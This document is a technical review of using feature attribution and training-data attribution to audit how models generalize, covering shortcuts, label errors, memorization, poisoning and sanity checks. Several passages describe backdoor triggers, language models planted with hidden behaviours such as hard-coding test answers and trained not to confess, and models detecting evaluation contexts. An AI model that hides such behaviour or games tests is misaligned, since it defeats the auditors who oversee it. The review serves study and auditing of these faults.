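# Example-based and feature-based explanations for auditing how a model generalizes

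## What an audit of generalization looks for

A machine-learning model learns a rule from examples, and that rule may differ from the one its designers wanted. An audit of generalization tries to establish which rule the model learned, and so how it will behave on inputs nobody has tested. Two families of explanation methods serve this purpose. Feature attribution scores each part of an input (a pixel, a region of an image, a word) by how much it contributed to one output. Example-based explanation identifies training examples, either because they resemble the input or because their estimated effect on the output is large.

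An audit of generalization typically looks for a model that scores well for the wrong reason. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest radiographs from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). On patients from those systems who were held out from training, the network reached an AUC of 0.931. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. On radiographs from a third system, in Indiana, the network's AUC was 0.815.

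The reason was the mix of patients. About 34% of the Mount Sinai radiographs carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, and a rule that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. Within a single hospital the network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH), so part of its overall score probably came from telling the hospitals apart. To test this, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the two training hospitals (0.732 and 0.739). When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, its score rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

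There is good evidence that the pneumonia model exploited information about which hospital an image came from, but little evidence that it used the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, and an auditor should keep those two claims separate. People often retell the case as one of a network that relied on the token, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes it roughly that way. But the heatmaps that show the token come from a separate network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital. Even that network had little need of the token, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

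A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how badly the model does on one example, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the training set. A gradient lists how fast the loss, or some other output, changes with a small change in each weight. One can also compute a gradient with respect to the pixels of an input. An internal representation is the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes from an input on the way to the output. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training.

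### The faults, and what counts as finding one

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the intended task. As a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the shapes moved. Location, shape and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) all fit the training data, so only test data from a different distribution can show which of them the network uses. In text datasets, shortcuts are also called annotation artifacts. The language model BERT, for instance, could beat chance on a test of argument comprehension by detecting the word "not".

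To claim that a model has learned a shortcut, an auditor has to show that the model relies on a feature and that it should not use that feature for the task. The second claim needs the judgment of someone who knows the domain. To test the first, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define a "spurious score" in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They add the suspect signal to inputs that the model puts in some other class, then measure how often the model switches to the class that the signal accompanied in training. They treat a score above 0.85 as proof of reliance and a score below 0.1 as proof of its absence. A heatmap that highlights the signal cannot replace this test.

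A label that an algorithm flags as wrong may be correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, flagged possible errors in ten common datasets by comparing a model's predicted probabilities with the given labels. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example (or each one in a sample, for the two largest datasets), and a label was counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors they reviewed. They confirmed 82 of 93 in a collection of newsgroup posts, but only 54 of 275 in the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Even so, on average at least 3.3% of all the test labels, which people use to judge models, were wrong.

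Memorization has an exact definition. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure it for training example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$ in the training set $S$, as

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \text{ trained on } S}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \text{ trained on } S \setminus i}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $h$ is the trained model and the probability runs over the randomness of training. A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it saw it. This need not be a fault. In the image collection ImageNet about 32% of training examples scored 0.3 or more, and they contributed about 3.4 percentage points of test accuracy, against 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The high scorers were a mixture of rare but correct cases and of outliers and wrong labels. An auditor who finds a memorized example therefore still has to work out which sort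 it is.

Poisoning differs from the other faults because it is deliberate. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a square of white pixels. Finding a working trigger does not establish poisoning. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) documents triggers of the same form in image and text models that nobody had attacked, and attributes them to problems in dataset creation and training. An auditor has stronger evidence after finding the planted examples and showing that a model retrained without them no longer misbehaves.

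Misgeneralization is behaviour on new inputs that follows from what a model learned but departs from what its designers intended. Shortcuts are one form of it. In language models it can be much harder to trace to a specific cause. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on a small dataset of economics questions with right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The model's views shifted the same way on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, while its general abilities stayed intact. This took only 200 questions. Each answer was factually defensible and passed moderation, so an auditor has no bad example to report. The finding is instead that training on one dataset produces the behaviour and training on a matched dataset with the opposite slant produces the opposite behaviour.

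### What each kind of explanation can show

In the university lecture *Instance explanations*, Covert and Lee (2022) picture the data as a table with features as columns and training examples as rows. Many feature attribution methods in effect examine what happens when a column is removed, while many example-based methods examine what happens when a row is removed.

Feature attribution explains a prediction by identifying the parts of the input that influenced it. It requires no training data, which makes it the only option for many outside auditors. It can show directly that a prediction depends on the corner of a radiograph, but not where the model learned to rely on that corner. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, give the example of a heatmap that marks a zebra's stripes without revealing whether the model learned stripes from zebras or from some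 unrelated pattern in the training images.

Example-based explanations relate a model's output to its training data. The simplest version retrieves nearest neighbours, the training examples whose internal representations are closest to that of the query (the input or output that the auditor wants explained). These neighbours show what the model treats as similar, but they did not necessarily cause the prediction. Training data attribution tries to estimate each example's effect on the output, giving a positive score to examples that supported it and a negative score to those that opposed it.

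Either way, the auditor gets a set of examples and has to work out what they have in common, which can be hard. Zech and colleagues found that a network could separate Mount Sinai's inpatient radiographs from its emergency ones with 100% accuracy. They had to look through the images by hand to learn that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were archived with inverted colours. Bacha and George propose a hybrid method, training-feature attribution, which finds influential training images and then marks the regions responsible for their influence. This should help when the shared feature is a tag or a patch, but it is less clear how it could help with the economics questions, where the slant is spread across the whole set. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) make the general point that a dataset's effects may not be observable from its individual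 datapoints.

### Three situations an auditor can be in

The same method can look excellent or useless depending on what the auditor already knows.

Confirming a known fault means checking whether the model uses a cue that somebody has already noticed, such as the hospital tag. The auditor can choose a radiograph with the tag, compute the attribution for the class associated with the tag, and compare it with the attribution for the same image without the tag. Most published successes of explanation methods are confirmations of this kind, including many that their papers describe as discoveries.

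An auditor who knows the symptom but not the cause has a harder job, with failing inputs to use as queries but no hypothesis to test. For example, accuracy may fall at a new hospital, or a chatbot may give an answer that nobody can explain. Example-based methods fit this situation most naturally, because the auditor wants to know where the behaviour came from.

An audit can also be an open search, in which the auditor doesn't know what signal to look for. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it uses a hospital tag in the images. She may never look at an image that has one. In their tests, example-based and feature-based methods that could detect a visible signal named in advance were ineffective when the signal was unknown.

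*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) sets up an open search for hidden behaviours in language models. An automated investigator, itself a language model, questions a chat model and then makes ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The investigator's tools include neither feature attribution nor training data attribution, but one of its failures seems likely to occur with those methods too. One target model had learned to hard-code the expected answers to programming tests. A tool that reads the model's internal activations found features about the format of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code instead of forming the right hypothesis.

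### Planted faults as ground truth

Grading an explanation requires knowing the correct answer, which nobody fully knows for a natural fault, so researchers plant faults. Adebayo and colleagues added a tag to the hand radiographs of one age group, trained a model on the result, and used the spurious score to verify that the model had learned to rely on the tag. They also trained models without the tag, which makes it possible to count false alarms. *Pando* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to follow a random decision tree over ten named input fields, so the fields that should matter for each decision are known exactly.

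Planted faults are less realistic than those that arise naturally. Label noise is the mildest case. Real annotators confuse a tiger with a cheetah far more often than with a CD player, but randomly flipped labels don't reflect this pattern. In language models, how a fault is planted can matter as much as the fault itself. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, sometimes through documents describing the behaviour and sometimes through chats demonstrating it, and then trained the models not to confess. Averaged over tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. They add that behaviours that emerge diffusely in ordinary training may be harder to find than any they planted.

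Researchers call a model with a planted fault a "model organism". In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that the training objective, the architecture and the way they generated the data all affected how easily interpretability methods exposed a behaviour, even after allowing for how strongly the model showed it. More realistic ways of planting the fault often made it harder to expose. Planting a fault can also damage the model, so *How to train your model organism* (2026) requires a test model to keep the general abilities of the model it started from.

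Planted faults are still useful. If a method misses an obvious fault that its testers planted, there is little reason to trust it to find natural ones. A good score on planted faults is weaker evidence, and probably overstates how well the method finds natural faults.

### What the auditor must have

An auditor's access often determines which method they use before they compare the methods' quality. The table lists the minimum access each method needs. Representer points are training examples weighted by their similarity to the query in the last layer. Gradient similarity compares the weight gradients of a training example and the query, and checkpoint tracing adds up these comparisons over training. An influence function estimates how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less.

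| Method | Access to the model | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Masking or altering parts of the input | Outputs only | None |
| Gradient-based saliency | Weights | None |
| Nearest neighbours | Weights, to compute representations | Inputs |
| Representer points | Weights, chiefly the last layer | Inputs and labels |
| Gradient similarity | Weights | Inputs and labels |
| Checkpoint tracing | Weights from several points in training | Inputs and labels |
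| Influence functions | Weights, and an estimate of the loss's curvature | Inputs and labels |
| Retraining without chosen examples | The training procedure, and the computing power to repeat it | Inputs and labels |

Every method except retraining also needs a query, and a poor one can make the audit fail. Adebayo and colleagues advise that the query contain the suspected signal, for both feature attribution and influence functions. Auditors can't follow this advice in an open search, because they don't yet have a signal to suspect.

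An auditor can also have access to the training data but not the model's weights. Graham and colleagues had every line of their fine-tuning data, but OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-4.1 private. They therefore couldn't use gradient methods on the model itself, but they could change the data and fine-tune again. Fine-tuning on 200 questions takes little compute, but retraining a model from scratch rarely does. Measuring memorization directly, one example at a time, would take millions of training runs on a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang needed fewer runs because they trained models on random 70% subsets and compared those trained with an example to those trained without it. This still took 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of two smaller datasets.

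## How input features are scored

Most feature attribution methods start from a single number, usually the logit $S_c(x)$, the raw score the model gives class $c$ for input $x$ before converting scores into probabilities. So the auditor first has to choose a class, which need not be the one the model predicted.

A toy model helps to show how the methods differ. Suppose a classifier computes its score for "horse" as

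$$S(a,t)=\min(1,\;a+2t),$$

where $a$ is the evidence from the animal's shape and $t$ the evidence from a copyright tag, each between 0 and 1. A photograph with both has $a=t=1$ and scores 1. Either cue alone would also give 1.

### Gradients

The plain input gradient is

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}.$$

The gradient measures how fast the class score would change if one pixel changed slightly. The auditor chooses only the class and whether to show signed or absolute values. The main weakness is saturation. In the toy photograph, the score is already at its maximum, so a small change to either cue doesn't affect it and both cues get a gradient of zero.

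Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, giving $x_i\,\partial S_c/\partial x_i$. In a linear model $w\cdot x$ this is $w_ix_i$, exactly what the feature adds to the score. In a deep network it is only a rough estimate of that contribution, and in the toy example it is still zero. The method also treats zero as "absent", so a black pixel stored as 0 scores zero however much the model relies on it. The auditor's choice of pixel scale therefore also affects the scores.

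SmoothGrad averages the gradients of $N$ noisy copies of the input:

$$E_{\text{sg}}(x)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}E_{\text{grad}}(x+g_n),\qquad g_n\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

This measures the average sensitivity in a neighbourhood of the input and produces less speckled maps. The auditor sets the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of copies. A little noise does not help with the toy photograph, because all the copies are still on the flat part of the function.

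### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get around saturation by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input. The baseline is an input meant to contain no signal, such as a black image. Feature $i$ scores

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

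A feature's score is its share of the change in output between the baseline $x'$ and the input $x$. The scores add up to the total change, $S_c(x)-S_c(x')$, a property called completeness.

In the toy, take the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$. A fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, the point is $(\alpha,\alpha)$ and the score is $\min(1,3\alpha)$. The gradient is $(1,2)$ until $\alpha=1/3$ and zero after that, so

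$$\text{IG}_a=1\times\tfrac13=\tfrac13,\qquad \text{IG}_t=2\times\tfrac13=\tfrac23 .$$

They sum to 1, which is $S(1,1)-S(0,0)$.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced steps. With $m=10$, only the steps at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 come before the score flattens, so the two features get 0.3 and 0.6, a total of 0.9. With $m=100$, the total is 0.99. If the total is too far from the exact value, the auditor should add steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

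Completeness holds for any baseline, so a correct total doesn't show that the baseline was sensible. From the baseline $(0,1)$, a picture with the tag and no horse, the score stays at 1 along the whole path, so both cues get zero and the total is still correct.

### Scores computed inside the network

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, whose layers produce feature maps: grids that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. It takes the maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, weights each by its average gradient over the $Z$ grid positions, and adds them up:

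$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M^c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes evidence against the class, so the map shows only where patterns that favour the class occur. The auditor chooses the class and the layer. The grid is often 7 by 7, stretched over an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell then covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a small tag can blur into whatever is next to it.

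Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient travels back through the network. An ordinary gradient passes through every ReLU unit that was active. The guided version also sets every negative gradient to zero on the way:

$$R^{l}=\mathbf 1[f^l>0]\;\mathbf 1[R^{l+1}>0]\;R^{l+1},$$

where $f^l$ is the unit's activation and $R^{l+1}$ the signal arriving from above. The pictures are crisp, but the result is no longer the derivative of anything the model computes, and it's hard to say what question the number answers. The auditor chooses only the class. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the Grad-CAM map.

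Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the whole output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. If $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributes to neuron $j$ in the layer above, then

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives each pixel a score, and the scores add up to the model's output, so each score is a share of the prediction. The auditor can choose different variants of the propagation rule for different layers. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks computing the same function can get different LRP scores, which cannot happen with gradients.

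### Scores from altered inputs

Occlusion, the most direct of these measurements, covers a patch $P$ and records the drop in the score, $S_c(x)-S_c(x_{\setminus P})$. The auditor chooses the size of the patch and what to fill it with. An auditor who masks one thing at a time can miss a shortcut when the model can also use a second cue. In the toy example, hiding either the animal or the tag alone leaves the score at 1.

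LIME cuts the image into segments, hides random subsets of them and fits a linear model to the results:

$$\min_{w_0,w}\;\sum_z\pi(z)\,\big(S_c(x_z)-w_0-w\cdot z\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Here $z$ lists which segments are visible, $x_z$ is the altered image, $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to images close to the original, and $\lambda$ keeps the coefficients small. Each coefficient estimates the average effect of showing its segment. The auditor chooses the segments, the fill and the weighting. If all four combinations of the two toy cues have equal weight and $\lambda=0$, each cue scores 1/2. Both scores move toward zero as the image with both cues hidden gets less weight.

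SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, the average effect of adding a feature over every order in which the features could arrive:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{U\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|U|!\,(d-|U|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(U\cup\{i\})-v(U)\big].$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(U)$ is the expected output when only the features in $U$ are known. In the toy example, whichever cue is added first gets all the credit, so each cue gets 1/2 on average. Integrated gradients gave 1/3 and 2/3. Both pairs of scores sum to 1. For a similar function, Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

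In SHAP, the auditor chooses $v$, which defines what it means for a feature to be missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares two common definitions. The interventional definition fills in missing features from reference inputs, regardless of the known features' values. The conditional definition averages the model's output over inputs that share the known features. The two definitions are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent, which they are not in a shortcut audit. If most tagged photographs show horses, for example, conditional SHAP can credit the tag even when the model ignores it, because a tag makes a horse more likely. Interventional SHAP avoids this problem but runs the model on unnatural combinations of features.

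### From single maps to an audit

Each map explains only one output, so an audit has to combine many maps. For text, the simplest way is to pool the top-scoring words from many inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues did something close to this with a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they want. They found sensible cues, such as "how many" for numbers, but also "charles" as a cue for a yes/no question. Common words can dominate such a list, so *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) divides each word's score by the word's frequency in English before looking for words that trigger needlessly defensive answers. A pooled list might also reveal a planted trigger.

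*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) shows how many choices go into a list of influential tokens (words or pieces of words). It looks for the tokens that lead two Phi-3 language models to classify a prompt as a test rather than real use. It scores each token's effect on the logit of "Evaluation" minus the logit of "Deployment", so a token that raised both logits equally would score zero. The scoring uses an all-zero baseline and 50 steps. The paper then sets the scores of the surrounding instructions to zero, pools the strongest tokens for and against, and uses a model to represent their meanings as vectors.

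Pixel scores cannot be pooled across images the way word scores can be pooled across texts, but heatmaps can be clustered. The strongest early case for feature attribution came from clustering them, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The paper examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a photograph benchmark with 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds statistics of small image patches to a linear model. Their average precision on horses was similar, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

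LRP heatmaps marked the horse and rider for the deep network, but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in that corner. The test photographs had the tags too, so test accuracy could not reveal the problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the heatmap to decide what to edit in the images, and the edits confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labeled the picture a horse.

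To avoid reading thousands of heatmaps, they built spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one common size.
3. Link each heatmap to its $k$ nearest neighbours and apply spectral clustering, which finds groups with many links inside and few between them.
4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues of the matrix that describes the links. Well-separated groups produce such a jump.
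5. Have a person inspect the clusters.

SpRAy found that the Fisher vector classifier used four strategies to recognize horses: relying on the horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, or hurdles and other riding scenery.

The aeroplane result is more impressive because nobody knew what to look for. The deep network takes square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes this mostly produced plain blue strips, which the network learned to use. People had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. SpRAy flagged the aeroplane class, and changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

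Both cues stay in roughly the same place, which probably made them easy to find. SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so a watermark that moved around would be less likely to form a clear cluster. SpRAy also requires someone to look at every class, which is practical for 20 classes but not for thousands. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) therefore ranks classes by how cleanly their clusters separate, so that people can start with the most suspicious.

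### Random weights and edge detectors

A heatmap that outlines the horse looks right even if it has nothing to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on the model by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, from the output layer down, and recomputing the map at each stage. If the map reflects what the network learned, it should change. They also compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from one that had memorized shuffled labels.

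The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. The maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM barely changed in the first test, even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions without using a model.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave intermediate results. In a photograph of a bird, the outline stayed visible through many stages of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When the scores kept their signs, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so its outline appears in the map regardless of the gradient. An auditor who looks only at unsigned maps can mistake this outline for an explanation of the model.

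Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that a method can fail the test because of the task rather than a flaw in the method. A typical ImageNet photograph has one object in the middle, so a trained and an untrained network might both respond to it, and similar maps could both be correct. They placed two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only the espresso determine the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for an untrained one.

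Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Noise does extremely well on the test because two noise maps never resemble each other. Also, if the lower layers don't respond to a lake's smooth surface, no change to the higher layers can make it affect the output, so a faithful map should stay partly the same when those layers are randomized. In their own test, they blurred regions in order of their scores and tracked the model's output. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

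The objection about lower layers does not explain why guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when every layer was random, but the replies are convincing against using the test to rank methods. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) makes the narrower point that a failure applies to one combination of network, method and task. That is enough for an auditor, because a map that looks the same after the whole audited model is randomized is no evidence of what that model learned. Researchers still run the test with some repairs. For example, *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticized.

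### The baseline problem

With a black baseline, integrated gradients give a black pixel a score of zero because $x_i-x'_i=0$, even if the model depends on a black mark. One can instead average the scores over several baselines. The averaged scores then add up to the output minus the mean baseline output, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) sets out.

Choosing a baseline is harder for text, because the usual one, a vector of zeros, corresponds to no word. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a model trained to predict the next word never learned to treat zeros as missing information. Its own model was trained to fill in masked tokens, so the mask is a natural baseline, but most large language models have no equivalent. *GrAInS* (2025)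 still found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried on language and vision-language models. These positions are compatible, since the best gradient method may still have a poor baseline. It seems wise to repeat the calculation with a second baseline and distrust any score that drops sharply.

Changing the scoring method can matter as much as changing the baseline. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

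### Do the failures persist in transformers?

Much of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Transformers, which now dominate language and much of computer vision, split the input into tokens (image patches, in vision) and use attention weights to set how much each token draws on the others. These weights don't directly measure a token's effect on the output, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out, so they may not be a good explanation of the output.

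How well a method works on one network design only weakly predicts how well it works on another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on a convolutional network and seven transformer-type networks, excluding incompatible combinations. It ranked the methods by how often the map's highest point fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was only 0.35. Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the box 98% of the time on the convolutional network and 93% on a standard vision transformer. On one network with a more efficient form of attention, the rate was 55%, below the 61% expected from a random point.

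Whether a map highlights the object is a questionable standard for an audit, though, because a correct map of the Fisher vector classifier would highlight the source tag and fail. Nishankar and colleagues also measured whether changing the high-scoring pixels changed the output, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but with standard settings the results were near zero for every method and could not distinguish between them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, reports that such tests are sensitive to the size of the altered patches, what replaces them, and which class's confidence the tester tracks.

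There is less evidence on weight randomization. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) both report that their maps changed greatly when they randomized a transformer's weights. But each tested maps from its own new design, so the results don't show that older methods would pass the same test. Larger models don't consistently produce better explanations either, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

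Language models write one token at a time, which creates a difficulty that image classifiers don't have. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) explains that attribution therefore has to proceed step by step as well. A 200-token answer has 200 sets of scores, and the auditor has to decide which of those tokens show the behaviour in question.

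## How training examples are scored

Some methods for scoring training examples only look up similar inputs, while others train hundreds of thousands of models. If a model has just two training examples, we can work out the correct scores and compare each method's scores with them.

Give every input two features, the evidence for an object and the strength of a tag. Example A, at (1, 3), is a photograph of a horse with a strong tag, and its label is 1. Example B, at (−1, 0), is an untagged photograph of something else, and its label is −1. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, minimizes

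$$\sum_i (w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $X$ has one training example per row. With $\lambda=1$ the weights are (0.524, 0.143). The object alone would separate A from B, but the model gives the tag some weight too. Suppose the auditor's query is an untagged horse at (1, 0), which scores 0.524, and she wants to know which training example that score came from.

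### Nearest neighbours

The cheapest method runs every training input through the network, records its internal representation $h_i$, and ranks the examples by how similar they are to the query's representation $h_t$. There are three common measures of similarity:

$$-\lVert h_t-h_i\rVert^2,\qquad \cos(h_t,h_i)=\frac{h_t\cdot h_i}{\lVert h_t\rVert\,\lVert h_i\rVert},\qquad h_t\cdot h_i .$$

The auditor also chooses which layer's representations to compare. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tested the raw input, the last hidden layer, and all hidden layers joined together. Similarity between raw inputs does not use the model at all. Joining all the layers is not much safer, because on some datasets the ranking stayed similar when a random model replaced the trained one. The last hidden layer, with Euclidean distance or cosine, is a better default.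 The plain dot product tends to give higher scores to vectors with large norms, so an example with an unusually large norm can score as similar to almost anything.

The nearest-neighbours method assumes that a model treats two inputs alike if it represents them alike. It does not use the labels or any information about the training process.

### Representer points

For the last layer of a network, an exact answer exists. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, write the class scores as $\Phi(x)=\Theta h$, where $\Theta$ holds the last layer's weights. They assume that training added a penalty $\lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert^2$ to the average loss over $n$ examples and continued until the gradient was zero:

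$$\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial\Phi_i}\,h_i^\top+2\lambda\Theta=0 .$$

Solving for $\Theta$ turns the weights into a weighted sum of training representations. Multiplying by the query's representation then gives

$$\Phi(x_t)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,(h_i\cdot h_t),\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial\Phi_i}.$$

Each term is the similarity between a training example and the query, multiplied by a weight $\alpha_i$ that has one entry per class. With the usual classification loss, the weight is proportional to the gap between the correct label and the predicted probabilities. Its entry is positive for the example's own class and negative for the others, and all entries are close to zero if the model already fits the example well. The method is in effect a nearest-neighbour search with weights that depend on the labels.

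Negative terms can be more informative than positive ones. In one case, a model mistook an antelope for a deer. Yeh and colleagues looked at the training images that most suppressed the antelope score and found that many showed an antelope with another animal and were labelled as the other animal. From those images, the model had learned to treat a small antelope in the picture as evidence for a different class.

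Most networks do not meet the method's conditions, so the auditor usually has to refit the last layer by adding the penalty and training the layer to reproduce the original model's outputs. On CIFAR-10 images, the refitted outputs correlated almost perfectly with the originals. But the auditor is then explaining a slightly different model, and two models can give the same outputs while depending on the training data in different ways.

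A more serious limitation for audits is that representer points depend only on the final layer's representation. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) contrasts them with influence functions, which can use the whole model. If an earlier layer learned to detect a hospital tag, representer points can't show which radiographs taught it to do so.

### Gradient similarity

A training example's score is either the dot product $g_t\cdot g_i$ or the cosine $\cos(g_t,g_i)$, where $g_i$ and $g_t$ are the gradients of the loss on the training example and the query with respect to the weights. If the gradients point the same way, a training step that lowers the loss on one input also lowers it on the other.

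The dot product estimates the effect of an ordinary training step, in which examples with large gradients move the weights further. Bacha and George motivate the cosine by starting from a step that lowers every training example's loss by the same small amount $\varepsilon$. That step is $-\varepsilon g_i/\lVert g_i\rVert^2$, and it lowers the query's loss by about

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{g_t\cdot g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert^2}.$$

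The cosine is a symmetric version of this, which divides by the length of each gradient once.

Gradients can cover every layer, so they contain more information than the last layer's representation. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) proves that, in a network without shared weights, two inputs whose outputs have the same gradient must also produce the same activation in every unit that affects the output. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of texts on the language model Llama 2 7B and found that the similarity of their embeddings poorly predicted the similarity of their gradients.

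Part of the difference comes from the labels. For a linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that the cosine splits into two factors,

$$\cos(g_t,g_i)=\cos(r_t,r_i)\,\cos(x_t,x_i),$$

where the residual $r$ is the list of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the rest). The residual factor is never negative for two examples with the same label, but it can be negative for examples with different labels. This favours training examples from the query's own class.

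The query therefore needs a label too. Hanawa and colleagues use the class the model predicted, which finds examples that support the prediction. When the prediction is wrong, an auditor can use the true label instead, and the highest-ranked examples are then those that pushed the model towards the right answer. It's easy to mix up which label was used, because the software produces a plausible list with either one.

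### Adding up over checkpoints

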